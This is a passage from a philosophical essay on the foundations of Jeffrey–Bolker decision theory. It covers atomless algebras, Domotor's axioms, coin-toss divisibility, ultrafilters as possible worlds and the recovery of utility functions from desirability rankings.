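- At the bottom, level with each other, are all the propositions that exclude g.

This ranking satisfies all of Bolker's axioms except atomlessness. It is complete and transitive because the list is. It is continuous because, in a finite algebra, a sequence of propositions that only widens or only narrows must eventually stop changing.

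To check averaging, take two incompatible propositions. If neither includes g, they rank equally with each other and with their disjunction. Otherwise exactly one includes g, and we can write that one as "S or g" and the other as T. "S or g" ranks above T. Their disjunction, "S or T or g", ranks below "S or g" because "S or T" is more probable than S, and above T because it includes g.

Impartiality applies to incompatible propositions A and B that rank level, and both must exclude g. A third proposition that isn't level with them must include g, so the test for equal probability compares "A or U or g" with "B or U or g", where U may be empty. By de Finetti's rule, the result depends only on which of A and B is more probable, whatever U is. The list has no ties, so the test never finds two propositions equally probable, and the ranking trivially satisfies the axiom as Bolker states it. The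 ranking also satisfies the stronger requirement that the test always shows the same proposition to be more probable.

Yet no probability and utility fit the ranking. If some pair did, we could set the value of the five bad atoms to 0 and that of g to 1 without loss of generality. The desirability of "S or g" would then be P(g) / (P(S) + P(g)), which rises as P(S) falls. To match the agent's preferences, P would have to order the sets S exactly as the list does, and no probability can.

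To show what is odd about this agent's beliefs, Snow proposes offering her either a $1 bet on each of the four propositions in the left column of the table or a $1 bet on each of the four in the right column. She thinks each proposition on the right is more probable than the one beside it, so she should expect the right column to pay more. But both columns pay the same whatever happens: $2 if 1, 3 or 4 is true, and $1 if 2 or 5 is true. Snow grants that this is less dramatic than a Dutch book, a set of bets on which someone is bound to lose. He concludes that she has broken no rule of rational belief, but that her beliefs have served her badly in a task they should help with.

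Even on this lenient view, no probability fits her four comparisons, although they satisfy averaging and impartiality. Suppose her ranking were part of a larger one that obeyed Bolker's axioms on an atomless algebra. By the theorem, some probability would fit the larger ranking. That probability would also fit her original ranking, which is impossible. So however she extended her preferences to an atomless algebra, she would violate one of the axioms.

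### Axioms for finite algebras

The contradiction in the parcel example suggests forbidding every combination of comparisons whose two sides balance. This works for lists of probabilities, by a result that Conder and Slinko attribute to Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg. A list that obeys de Finetti's rule comes from a probability if and only if it satisfies these cancellation conditions, meaning that it contains no set of comparisons, with repeats allowed, in which every element appears equally often on both sides.

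The checks needed to guarantee that a list of comparisons fits some probability get longer as the set of elements grows. With five elements, it is enough to check combinations of up to four different comparisons, while six elements require up to five. Fishburn conjectured that the number is always one less than the number of elements, but Conder and Slinko found lists of comparisons for seven elements that pass every check on up to six comparisons and still fit no probability. Since Fishburn had proved that the number is never lower than he conjectured, no check of fixed length is enough for all finite sets.

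Domotor (1978), in *Axiomatization of Jeffrey utilities*, did the same for preferences. He used two axioms: that the agent can compare any two propositions, and a condition he called projectivity. The idea behind projectivity is easiest to follow with a weighted difference between two propositions:

W(A, B) = P(A) × P(B) × (des(B) − des(A))

W(A, B) is positive if B ranks above A, negative if B ranks below A, and zero if they rank equally. Since v is desirability times probability, W(A, B) also equals P(A) × v(B) − P(B) × v(A). If A or B is divided into incompatible parts, W(A, B) is therefore the sum of the values of W for those parts, unlike a difference in desirability.

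In the parcel example, let S and T be the left and right entries of one row of the table. The agent prefers "S or g" to "T or g", so W("T or g", "S or g") must be positive. Dividing both propositions into their parts gives W(T, g) − W(S, g), because S and T are level and W(g, g) is zero. Across the four rows, each of the five elements appears as often among the Ts as among the Ss, so these differences add up to zero, which is impossible because all four are positive.

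Adding up is not enough by itself, because the weighted differences must also come from a single P and a single v. That requires a further equation for every four propositions:

W(A, B) × W(C, D) + W(A, C) × W(D, B) + W(A, D) × W(B, C) = 0

This is why projectivity concerns groups of four propositions and products of two differences. Fishburn explains it in terms of probability and utility. Suppose that, for any number of such groups, the products W(A, B) × W(C, D) add up to zero. Suppose also that B ranks at least as high as A in every group, and D at least as high as C in every group but the last. Every product before the last is then zero or positive, so the last cannot be positive. If B ranks above A in the last group, D cannot rank above C there.

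The axiom cannot be stated in terms of probabilities, since its purpose is to establish that they exist. *Preference Logic and Its Measurement-Theoretic Semantics*, by the logician Satoru Suzuki (2008), therefore replaces the sum with a condition on lists of four worlds, one drawn from each proposition in a group. For each group, the condition has eight signed terms on one side of an equation and twenty-four on the other.

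For finite algebras, Domotor's two axioms are necessary and sufficient for a representation. Every ranking of the rain, train and library algebra that comes from the desirability formula satisfies them, but the parcel ranking does not. Transitivity and impartiality follow from the two axioms. Domotor also treated Boolean algebras in general, but Fishburn describes the representation in that case as nonstandard, meaning that it uses a number system larger than the real numbers. According to Suzuki, Domotor's theorem is the only known theorem for expected utility whose conditions are both necessary and sufficient.

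Domotor's axioms do not restore uniqueness, because the student's ranking satisfies them and both columns of her table still fit it. The axioms are also less simple than Bolker's. Fishburn says projectivity illuminates the mathematical structure but has "little intuitive appeal", and he considers Domotor's theory unsatisfactory as a general account of rational choice. He has a similar complaint about a condition involving abstract polynomial rings, which Marcel Richter published in 1975 for a finite theory like Savage's.

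These complaints matter less for Suzuki's purpose than for an argument that rational people must have probabilities. Suzuki wants to know which logical laws hold for preferences that come from a probability and a utility, and an exact condition is valuable for that even if nobody finds it obvious. An argument that rational people must have probabilities needs axioms that people can recognize as demands on themselves. A person can see that "A or B" shouldn't be both better news than A and better news than B, but projectivity is hard to accept without first accepting that preferences ought to come from a probability and a utility, which the argument was supposed to show.

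More recent work has gone back to rich domains. Samet and Schmeidler (2022), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, give seven axioms for a ranking of events by desirability. One of them, modeled on an axiom of Savage's, says that the space of possibilities divides into "small" events, and it serves much of the purpose that atomlessness serves for Bolker. Unlike Jeffrey's theory, theirs includes consequences. In their example, Eve has submitted a paper to a journal and cares only whether the journal accepts it, rejects it or asks for a revision. "The journal accepts the paper" is exactly as desirable to her as "the journal accepts the paper and Alice is the editor who handled it". Only three cases differ in value for Eve, but the events must still divide further so that her probabilities can be inferred from her preferences, and these further divisions can concern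 things she does not care about.

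## Is it reasonable to demand endless division of a rational agent?

Eve can distinguish the cases in which Alice handled her paper from the cases in which another editor did, although she doesn't care who handled it. Coin tosses give everybody distinctions of this kind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses them to defend atomlessness. Any proposition divides in two according to how some coin would land, a second toss divides each half again, and the tosses need not end.

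### Two coins and a university place

The student whose algebra has three atoms will get a place at her first choice (a, worth 1), a place at her second choice (b, worth 0.6) or no place (c, worth 0). Her ranking fitted two assignments of probabilities to a, b and c. The b-heavy assignment (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) makes b more probable than a, and the a-heavy assignment (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) makes a more probable than b.

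Suppose that someone also tosses two fair coins that have nothing to do with her application. Compare b with the proposition "a, or c and the coins do not both land heads". Three of the four possible results of the tosses fit this description, so the proposition covers all of a and three quarters of c. Its desirability is

- 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.75 × 0.3) ≈ 0.57 on the b-heavy assignment
- 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.75 × 0.3) = 0.64 on the a-heavy assignment

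Since b is worth 0.6 on both, a student whose probabilities favor b prefers b to the mixture of a and c, and a student whose probabilities favor a prefers the mixture. Adding the coins therefore lets us tell the two students apart by their preferences, which we could not do with the bare atoms alone.

A single toss would not have been enough. Mixing a with half of c gives 0.67 on the b-heavy assignment and 0.73 on the a-heavy one, and both beat b. In general the mixture ties with b when it contains a share of c equal to 2/3 × P(a) / P(c). That share is 2/3 on the b-heavy assignment and 8/9 on the a-heavy one, and two tosses are the fewest that offer a share in between. More tosses offer finer shares, so the student's answers confine P(a) / P(c) more and more closely:

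| Tosses | Limits on P(a) / P(c) if she is b-heavy | Limits if she is a-heavy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 and 1.5 | 0.75 and 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 and 1.125 | 1.125 and 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.94 and 1.125 | 1.31 and 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.94 and 1.03 | 1.31 and 1.41 |

The actual ratios are 1 and 1.33. An observer who knows the three values can measure P(b) in the same way, by comparing "b or c" with mixtures of c and part of a, and so can work out all three probabilities as precisely as he likes.

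The observer can check the coins against the student's preferences. If she ranks "c and heads" and "c and tails" equally, the toss doesn't matter to her. If she also ranks "a, or c and heads" and "a, or c and tails" equally, then by the test for equal probability she thinks the two halves of c are equally probable. Without the coins, the observer had nothing to apply that test to.

The proposition "a, or c and the coins do not both land heads" is a strange thing to have a preference about, but the student could learn that it is true. A friend who has seen both the letter and the coins might tell her that she didn't get her second choice, and that it isn't the case that she got no place and both coins landed heads. She can ask herself whether she would rather hear this or that she got her second choice.

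### Division that changes no value

In the enlarged algebra, a can be divided forever, but every part of it is worth 1. Likewise, b and c can be divided forever, and every part of each has the same value as the whole. So the algebra is atomless, but the finest outcomes that matter to the student are still the three she started with.

This is a problem for Broome's claim that an atomless algebra contains no propositions that play the role of Savage's consequences. He argues that the value of every proposition depends on the probabilities of the ways it could be true. That is right about the swim, where the chance of cramp matters. But a is worth 1 however probable heads is, since any average of 1 and 1 is 1. Atomlessness guarantees that a can be divided, but not that its parts differ in value. Someone who believes in outcomes with a fixed value can therefore accept atomlessness.

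The assumption is compatible with there being complete worlds, but it requires the student to give each of them probability zero. Suppose she gives a probability of one in a billion to an exact hypothesis about the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe, from which every later event follows. The hypothesis already determines how every coin lands, so no toss divides it, and neither does anything else. An atomless algebra in which every proposition has positive probability therefore cannot contain it. It is hard to see why reason alone should forbid her from giving the hypothesis that probability.

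It is also hard to use coins to divide the proposition "nobody ever tosses a coin again". The encyclopedia's wording, how a coin *would* land, is meant to cover such cases, but it works only if there is a fact about how an untossed coin would have landed. Other irrelevant details, such as the exact position of a leaf, can replace the coins, as long as there are always more of them.

Jeffrey does not seem to have regarded atomlessness as a doctrine about worlds. In *Frameworks for preference* (1974) he says that an agent ranks propositions, which are "(nearly enough) sets of possible states of nature". He argues there against Savage's separation of acts, states and consequences, because he wants to count the agent and her acts as parts of nature. This position does not require atomlessness, and in *Axiomatizing the logic of decision* he assigns utilities to the individual points of his models.

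Jeffrey also had a practical reason for not caring much whether there are atoms. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, he considers someone who hears a recording of Shakespeare and knows that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. She first thinks the two about equally likely, but after hearing the voice she is 90 percent sure that it is Gielgud. Her new probability for anything else, such as that the reader loved Vivien Leigh, is the average of its old probabilities given Olivier and given Gielgud, weighted 0.1 and 0.9. This rule is correct when the voice has changed her mind only about who is reading. In an algebra whose atoms have probabilities that add up to 1, she can always apply the rule to the atoms, but then she needs a new probability for every atom, which Jeffrey says is to "start over from scratch". In practice, a person can only use the rule with a division much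 coarser than the atoms.

### Demands on the agent and demands on the domain

If atomlessness isn't a belief about worlds, perhaps it isn't a demand on the agent either. Elliott, in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, calls an axiom structural if a numerical representation can exist without it. By this definition, atomlessness is structural but averaging is not. An axiom can be necessary for a representation without being a requirement of reason, so the two claims need separate arguments.

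The money pump is such an argument for transitivity. Suppose you like B at least as much as A and C at least as much as B, but you prefer A to C. If you hold A, you should be willing to swap it for B, swap B for C, and then hand over C and a small sum of money to get A back. You now have what you started with, less the money. The student faces no similar threat for having only three atoms. She hasn't thought about coins, but she has made no foolish trade and has contradicted nothing she believes.

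A representation requires the preference ranking to be complete, but many philosophers deny that rationality requires this. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, an agent is asked to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. The agent can decline to rank these without making a mistake.

Structural axioms mainly serve to secure uniqueness. Elliott's rule of thumb is that the more structure a theorem assumes, the fewer numerical representations fit, and he warns that an impressive uniqueness result may reflect little more than the strength of the structural assumptions. In the student's case, for example, only the coins separate the a-heavy probabilities from the b-heavy ones.

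Some ways of getting uniqueness are much more intrusive than adding coins. Solvability, an axiom that Elliott discusses, says that if an agent finds p at least as probable as q, then some r makes "q or r" exactly as probable as p. On a finite algebra, given the other axioms, this forces all atoms with nonzero probability to be equally probable. The student would have to give a, b and c a third each. Adding coins doesn't restrict her opinions about her application.

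Atomlessness isn't the only such addition that works. Mackenzie (2016) proves that comparisons of probability can fix a unique probability even when there are atoms. His theorem requires a continuity condition and, for each atom, three incompatible propositions, each made up of less probable atoms and each at least as probable as that atom. For example, a light bulb might have a one in five chance of failing on each day it is still working. The atoms are the days on which it might fail, with probabilities 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and so on. The days after any given day together have four times its probability, and they can be sorted into three groups that are each at least as probable as that day. Propositions in this algebra can't all be divided endlessly, but there are infinitely many atoms of ever smaller probability instead. Mackenzie's theorem is about comparisons of probability, so it does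 not establish what preferences over such an algebra would determine.

### Having the preferences and being able to have them

The coin argument shows that the divisions are available, but not that anyone has preferences about them. With two tosses the student's seven possible propositions become 4,095, and with four tosses they become about 281 trillion. Bolker's theorem requires a ranking of all of these and of everything that further tosses add.

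Jeffrey agreed that nobody has such a ranking. He called a complete ranking of a rich algebra "humanly unattainable" and actual rankings "fragmentary", so he required less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most decision theorists have followed him in asking only that preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that one could fill them in without violating any requirement of reason. There the idea is applied to gaps in a ranking, like the one between literacy and long life. The reply on behalf of atomlessness applies it to missing propositions as well, so the student needn't rank the tosses as long as some ranking of them would fit the preferences she has.

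Suppose an agent ranks every possible proposition in a finite algebra. Her preferences can be extended to a ranking that obeys all of Bolker's axioms exactly when they fit some probability and utility. If they do, we can construct the extension by adding an endless series of fair coin tosses, letting every piece keep the value of the proposition it came from, and ranking the results by the desirability formula. The converse follows from the argument that ruled out any extension of the parcel ranking, since any probability and utility that fit the larger ranking also fit the smaller one.

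Extendibility therefore admits the same agents as Domotor's projectivity, and it is far easier to understand. It admits the student but excludes the agent whose parcel may go astray in five ways, because no probability measure fits her ranking. It also removes the objection that a tree of coin tosses can't divide a fully deterministic hypothesis, since the extension is only a test of consistency and its coins can be fictitious.

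Jeffrey uses an analogy with logic to explain why someone whose actual preferences are in order should care about propositions she will never consider. Nobody has an opinion on every sentence of a language, yet a set of opinions is consistent if and only if one could consistently extend it to every sentence. Jeffrey credits de Finetti with a similar result for degrees of belief, that numbers assigned to some sentences are immune to a Dutch book if and only if they extend to a probability on all of them. For example, someone who gives A probability 0.3 and B probability 0.8 has not committed herself to a particular probability for "A and B", which can be any number from 0.1 to 0.3. If she discovers that A and B are incompatible, no number will work, and she has to revise one of the first two.

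The analogy is good, but it fails in an important respect. Inconsistent opinions can't all be true, and incoherent degrees of belief expose a person to certain loss. We can recognize both faults without mentioning extensions. No one has pointed to a fault of this kind in the parcel agent, and Snow, who examined beliefs like hers, concluded that they break no rule. The complaint against her is that any extension would violate one of Bolker's axioms. That complaint is only as strong as the axioms, and one of them is impartiality, which Jeffrey did not claim was obvious. Appealing to extendibility therefore replaces the need to justify atomlessness with a need to justify impartiality.

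The student's ranking also has both a b-heavy extension and an a-heavy one, and nothing in her present preferences favors either. Applying the theorem to the extensions shows only that she *could* have definite probabilities, not that she does. Jeffrey accepted this and represented a person's state of belief by the whole set of probability functions that fit her preferences. He noted that in his theory even a complete ranking normally fits infinitely many such functions.

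Such a set can still contain a good deal of information. Jeffrey gives the example of someone with two short rankings that share only W, the proposition that is bound to be true:

- A and B rank level at the top, then W, then "not A" and "not B", which rank level.
- C ranks highest, then D, then W, then "not C", then "not D".

He has no preference between A and C, and he does not rank "A and B". Yet his two short rankings imply, without the help of a coin, that A and B are equally probable and that C is less probable than D. To see the second result, set the desirability of W at 0. The probability-weighted average of the desirabilities of C and "not C" is then 0, so the odds on C equal the badness of "not C" divided by the goodness of C. The same holds for D. Since C is better than D, and "not C" is less bad than "not D", the odds on C are lower.

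Elliott makes a similar point against critics who treat any failure of uniqueness as a disaster. He argues that weakening the unrealistic axioms usually leaves bounds on a person's degrees of belief, and that these can be tight. He cites the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who sketched the first theory of this kind in 1926 and declined to work out all the mathematics because it would be like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two". In the student example, the tightness of the bounds depends heavily on how much she has ranked. With no coins and P(c) fixed at 0.3, P(a) has a wide range, from 0.19 to 0.44. If she is b-heavy, four tosses narrow this to between 0.28 and 0.31. Asking her about four tosses is a modest demand, and precision to two decimal places doesn't require infinitely many.

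Bradley builds his account of limited agents on coherently extendable preferences too, and he denies that reason requires us to have opinions about everything or to be aware of every possibility. These denials raise different problems. The student understands coins and could form the missing preferences, but someone who lacks the concepts for a distinction can't form preferences that depend on it.

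### A finite number of tosses and an infinite number

The coin defense has a further gap. Bolker's algebra must be complete as well as atomless, and the propositions that some fixed number of tosses is sure to settle do not form a complete algebra. With b-heavy probabilities, for instance, no such proposition mixes a with the 2/3 share of c needed to tie with b, because a fixed number of tosses gives only multiples of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. "The first head comes on an odd-numbered toss" does have probability 2/3, because 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3, but it is an infinite disjunction.

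That example is easy to grasp, but most of the others are not. Finitely many tosses settle only countably many propositions, each with a finite description. Completing the algebra adds continuum many more. A language with a finite alphabet has only countably many sentences, so most of the new propositions have no sentence that expresses them. Requiring an agent to rank these is a much stronger demand than asking her to consider one more toss.

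Savage's theory has the same difficulty. His proof needs a collection of events that is closed under countable disjunctions. Yet he didn't want to require that probabilities add up over infinitely many events, because he thought the idea too sophisticated to impose on every rational agent. He admitted that it was "peculiar" to insist on the infinite disjunctions all the same, but saw no other way to get numerical probabilities. In *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, Gaifman and Liu (2017) remove the difficulty by proving that Savage's other axioms fix a unique probability without the infinite disjunctions.

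Gaifman and Liu's case for the change depends on which idealizations are harmless. Like Savage, they allow the ideal agent unlimited powers of deduction and computation, but they object to requiring the agent to conceive of impossible things and weigh them alongside everyday ones. They argue that if the idealization goes too far, the theory is no longer about anyone's probabilities and becomes abstract mathematics. Suppose a traveler's flight may be canceled. Savage's theory needs an act that has the consequence "I arrive by plane" in every state, even one in which there is no flight. Gaifman and Liu replace this assumption with a much weaker one, that at least two acts of unequal value each have a single consequence across all states. As a result, their theorem covers only acts with finitely many possible consequences, which they consider enough for any real decision.

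By their standard, propositions about finitely many tosses are acceptable. Gaifman and Liu use a similar construction themselves. They start from a finite model that satisfies Savage's first six axioms except the one about divisibility, and enlarge it through a series of finite models whose limit satisfies that axiom too. The student's algebra grows in the same way, from 3 atoms to 6, 12 and 24, and each stage contains only ordinary propositions. The infinite disjunctions are harder to justify. Bolker at least avoids Savage's problem, because his continuity axiom uses them, but an agent still has to rank them.

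Gaifman and Liu's proof, as it stands, does not carry over to Bolker's theorem. It assumes an agent who can say which of any two events is more probable. In Savage's theory, bets reveal this, but in Jeffrey's theory, the test for equal probability works only on propositions that the agent finds equally desirable.

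## Can possible worlds be recovered from an atomless algebra?

Every proposition about a fixed number of coin tosses leaves the later tosses open, so none of them describes a complete world. An endless list of heads and tails makes each of these propositions either true or false. The list is not a proposition in the algebra, but it amounts to an ultrafilter, which is a consistent choice, for every proposition, of either that proposition or its negation. Every Boolean algebra has ultrafilters, even if it has no atoms, so something like worlds is always available. On the algebras that Bolker's theorem requires, however, ultrafilters lack a property we would expect worlds to have.

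### Worlds as ultrafilters

An ultrafilter is a set of propositions that contains exactly one of A and "not A" for every A in the algebra. If it contains A and B, it also contains "A and B", and it contains everything its members imply. On the algebra of rain, train and library, an ultrafilter includes an answer to each of the three questions, so there are eight ultrafilters, one for each atom. What I will call the coin algebra contains every proposition that some fixed number of tosses is sure to settle. It has one ultrafilter for every endless sequence of heads and tails. The propositions of the coin algebra fit in a single numbered list, but there are as many sequences as points on a line.

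In the 1930s Marshall Stone proved that every Boolean algebra is isomorphic to an algebra of sets of ultrafilters. His proof represents each proposition A by the set of all ultrafilters that contain it. The complement of this set represents "not A", and the intersection of the sets for A and B represents "A and B". Their union represents "A or B", since an ultrafilter that contains neither A nor B contains "not A and not B" and so cannot contain "A or B".

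We still have to check that different propositions get different sets. Suppose A does not imply B, so that "A and not B" is possible. We start with "A and not B" and go through the other propositions one at a time, adding each proposition D if it is compatible with the conjunction of everything chosen so far, and adding "not D" otherwise. One of the two can always be added, because every possible proposition is compatible with D or with "not D". At the end we have an ultrafilter that contains A but not B.

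This procedure works if one can list the propositions. The line-segment algebra has too many to list, so the proof needs a weak form of the axiom of choice, the principle that one can make infinitely many selections without a rule for making them. Holliday (2024), in *Possibility Semantics*, notes that this weak form does not follow from the other standard axioms of set theory. So for a large algebra the theorem guarantees that ultrafilters exist but does not show how to construct one.

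In an atomless algebra, no proposition belongs to exactly one ultrafilter. Any possible A divides into two smaller possible propositions, each of which belongs to some ultrafilter. These two ultrafilters are different, and both contain A.

### Does the completion contain worlds?

One might look for worlds among the propositions of a larger algebra. Abram Demski's essay *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) points out that Jeffrey and Bolker need not assume worlds. In a discussion of the essay, a commenter proposed defining worlds as the atoms of the algebra's completion. The commenter's example was the algebra of finite conditions on an endless string of bits, which is the coin algebra with 0 and 1 in place of tails and heads. The commenter thought that its completion has an atom for each endless string. The person who replied accepted this and asked only whether utility should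 be a function of such atoms.

The completion has no atoms either. The completion of an algebra is a complete algebra that contains the original one, and in which every possible proposition is implied by some possible proposition in the original. Let X be a possible proposition in the completion of the coin algebra. Then some possible proposition A about, say, the first ten tosses implies X. The eleventh toss divides A, so it also divides X, and X is not an atom. Holliday constructs this completion explicitly from finite sequences of yes/no answers.

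In the completion, "every toss lands heads" is impossible, so it is not an atom. It would have to imply, for every n, that the first n tosses land heads. But every possible proposition in the completion is implied by some possible proposition about finitely many tosses, which is compatible with tails on any later toss. So no possible proposition implies that all the tosses land heads.

The commenter's atoms do exist in the algebra of all sets of infinite sequences, which is called the canonical extension of the coin algebra. This algebra is complete, and its atoms are the sets containing exactly one sequence. Using it instead of the completion would make the definition of a world work, but its atoms correspond one for one to the ultrafilters, so the definition would add nothing to Stone's theorem.

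Neither algebra suits Bolker's theorem. The canonical extension has atoms, and the completion makes probability discontinuous. If the coin is fair and the tosses are divided into blocks of one, two, three, and so on, the chance that no block is all heads is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 0.289. In the completion, however, "no block is all heads" is impossible, because however finitely many tosses land, a later block can still be all heads. "Some block is all heads" is therefore certain. But the probability that one of the first n blocks is all heads never exceeds about 0.711 for any n, so the probability would jump to 1 in the limit. Rankings built on it would also jump, which Bolker's continuity axiom rules out.

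An algebra that does suit the theorem starts with the sets of sequences to which a fair coin gives a probability, and treats two sets as the same if they differ by probability zero. Mathematicians call an algebra made in this way a measure algebra. The three ways of enlarging the coin algebra compare as follows:

| Enlarged algebra | "Every toss lands heads" | "No block is all heads" | Atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
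| Completion | impossible | impossible | none |
| Measure algebra | impossible | possible, with probability 0.289 | none |
| Canonical extension | possible | possible | one for each sequence |

The line-segment algebra is the same measure algebra, described differently. Writing each position on the segment in binary, with 1 as heads and 0 as tails, turns it into a sequence of coin tosses. The position 1/3, for example, is 0.010101… in binary, which gives tails, heads, tails, heads and so on. Some positions, such as 1/2, have two binary forms, but these positions have total length zero.

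### Ultrafilters and infinite conjunctions

Ultrafilters respect conjunctions of finitely many propositions by definition. On a measure algebra with no atoms, none of them respects all infinite conjunctions.

Suppose U is an ultrafilter on the line-segment algebra, and we cut the segment into 2ⁿ equal parts. U contains "the point lies in this part" for exactly one part. If it did so for none, it would contain all 2ⁿ negations and therefore their conjunction, which is impossible. When we cut every part in half again, the new part must lie inside the old one, because U cannot contain incompatible propositions. U therefore contains propositions placing the point in a half of the segment, a quarter inside that half, an eighth inside that quarter, and so on. The conjunction of all these propositions has a length of at most 1/2ⁿ for every n, so its length is zero and it is the impossible proposition.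 U therefore contains each of the propositions but not their conjunction.

The proof uses only repeated halving, so it applies to every algebra with a ranking that satisfies Bolker's axioms. It shows that ultrafilters on these algebras are odd as worlds. If P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on are all true in a world, we expect their conjunction to be true there too, but such an ultrafilter can contain them all without containing their conjunction.

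Ultrafilters are also more specific than positions on the segment. The parts that U selects close in on a single position, which may be the left end, 0. Suppose the segment has stripes from 1/2 to 1, from 1/8 to 1/4, from 1/32 to 1/16, and so on. Any interval that starts at 0, however short, is partly striped and partly bare. So some of the ultrafilters that close in on 0 contain "the point is on a stripe", and others contain its negation. Finer patterns of stripes divide these ultrafilters further, so infinitely many of them close in on 0.

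This problem does not arise for an agent who considers only propositions about finitely many tosses. Her ultrafilters are ordinary sequences of heads and tails, and her algebra does not contain the proposition "no block is all heads". The conflict appears when we add the infinite conjunctions that Bolker's theorem requires, which were also the hardest part of his algebra to justify as something an agent should rank.

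The standard repair is to ignore sets of probability zero a second time. Mathematicians take all the ultrafilters on a measure algebra and give the set that represents A the same probability as A. The ultrafilters that contain all of U's nested parts form a set that represents no possible proposition. But this set lies inside sets of probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so its own probability is zero. If we ignore differences of probability zero, infinite conjunctions match infinite intersections again. Jamneshan and Tao (2020), in *Foundational aspects of uncountable measure theory*, call the result the canonical model of the algebra. *On the foundations of logic and probability, II. Modal probability spaces* (2026) applies the same construction to logic, representing a probability on the sentences of a formal language as a probability on a space of ultrafilters, again up to sets of probability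 zero.

So we can recover worlds, but only as members of a large collection from which any single one could be removed without affecting anything. Jamneshan and Tao describe the algebra as a "pointless" version of the space, with the sets of probability zero deleted. They often prefer the algebra because the union of uncountably many sets of probability zero can have positive probability, and working with the algebra mostly avoids this difficulty.

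### Recovering a utility function

Although no proposition picks out a single point, the desirabilities of propositions determine a utility for almost every point. In the line-segment example, the utility at each point is its distance x from the left end, so every interval has the desirability of its midpoint. Suppose we know only the desirabilities and want to find the utility at 1/3. We can look at smaller and smaller parts of the segment that contain 1/3:

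| Part of the segment | Desirability |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 1/2 | 0.25 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 0.375 |
| 1/4 to 3/8 | 0.3125 |
| 5/16 to 3/8 | 0.3438 |
| 5/16 to 11/32 | 0.3281 |

The desirabilities approach 1/3, which is the utility there.

To see why this works for other rankings, imagine that someone picks a point at random and tells the agent which half of the segment it is in, then which quarter, and so on. By the desirability formula, the desirability at each stage is the average, weighted by probability, of the two values it might take at the next stage. A sequence with this property is a martingale, and it converges with probability 1 as long as its average absolute value stays bounded.

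The reason is that nobody can expect to profit from a fair market. Suppose the desirabilities stay between 0 and 1, and a trader buys whenever the price is 0.4 or less and sells whenever it next reaches 0.6 or more. Each completed trade earns her at least 0.2. She has at most one unfinished trade at any time, and she can lose at most 0.4 on it. Her expected profit is zero, so the expected number of completed trades is at most 0.4 / 0.2 = 2, however long she continues. The probability that the price swings between 0.4 and 0.6 forever is therefore zero. The same argument works for any pair of levels, so the price converges with probability 1.

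The limits form a utility function u on the points. By a result called the Radon–Nikodym theorem, there is a u for which

des(A) = (1 / P(A)) × ∫ u dP, where the integral is over A

This is the desirability formula with points in place of finitely many cases. The theorem requires v to be zero wherever P is zero, which always holds in a measure algebra because only the impossible proposition has probability zero. Any two functions that satisfy the equation differ only on a set of probability zero, and the limits above agree with them almost everywhere.

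At some points there may be no limit. Suppose that points on the painted stripes are worth 1 and bare points are worth 0. The whole segment then has desirability 2/3, the interval from 0 to 1/2 has desirability 1/3, the interval from 0 to 1/4 has desirability 2/3 again, and the values keep alternating as we halve the interval. They never settle on a value for the point 0, so we can give it any utility.

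The ultrafilters that close in on 0 do have definite values. The value is 1 if the ultrafilter contains "the point is on a stripe" and 0 if it contains the negation. More generally, if all desirabilities are between 0 and 1, we can divide this range into ten bands. For each ultrafilter, there is exactly one band such that the ultrafilter contains the proposition that the utility is in that band, and any possible proposition that implies this one has a desirability in the same band. Using more bands gives the ultrafilter's value more precisely. Jamneshan and Tao state the corresponding theorem for their canonical model, in which every bounded measurable function agrees almost everywhere with exactly one continuous function. So a bounded utility has one natural version on ultrafilters, even where it has none on positions.

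The recovered utility still depends on the choice of P and v, and Bolker's uniqueness theorem leaves some freedom in choosing them. If u(x) = x and probability is spread evenly, one of his transformations changes the probability density at each point x to x + 1/2 and the utility to x / (x + 1/2). The right half of the segment now has probability 5/8 instead of 1/2, but every proposition keeps its rank. Points farther to the right are better in both versions, but the ranking does not determine how much better.

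The algebra also does not determine what the points are. The binary description turned positions on a segment into sequences of coin tosses. If we instead use the odd-numbered digits of each position as one coordinate and the even-numbered digits as another, we get positions in a square. If we ignore sets of probability zero, all three descriptions give the same algebra, so the same ranking can be about points on a line, points in a square or coin tosses. Jamneshan and Tao report that sequences of 0s and 1s can supply the points for any probability algebra that satisfies a countability condition, but that this choice is not fully canonical.

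We can also calculate averages without choosing any points. *Categorical Geometry and Integration Without Points* (2011) defines measurable functions on these algebras and extends the usual theory of integration to them. The commenter under Demski's essay suggested doing this for utility by matching each range of numbers with a proposition, instead of matching each world with a number. With u(x) = x, the range from 0.2 to 0.3 goes with "the point lies between 0.2 and 0.3". To estimate the desirability of A, we multiply the midpoint of each range by the probability of its proposition given A, and add up the results. With ten ranges of width 0.1, the error is at most 0.05, and narrower ranges make it as small as we like. The utility function then only summarizes which propositions go with which ranges of value. Whether an agent with limited powers could compute it is a separate question.

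### Truth without worlds

Besides carrying utility, worlds help explain what "not" and "or" mean. If propositions are sets of worlds, "not A" is true in the worlds outside the set for A, and "A or B" is true in any world where A is true or B is true. Without worlds, we need another account of what these words mean.

The philosopher Lloyd Humberstone proposed one in 1981 under the name possibility semantics, and Holliday has since developed it. In place of worlds it has possibilities, which can leave questions open. That it is raining in Beijing is a possibility, although it leaves open whether the wind is blowing there. One possibility refines another if it settles at least as much, and settles the same things in the same way. A world would be a possibility that nothing else refines. The rules for the connectives use refinements:

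- "Not A" is true at a possibility if A is not true at any of its refinements.
- "A or B" is true at a possibility if each of its refinements has a further refinement at which A is true or B is true.

A possibility counts as one of its own refinements. In Holliday's example, a possibility can settle that a particle is spin up or spin down without settling which, whereas a world has to make one of the two true.

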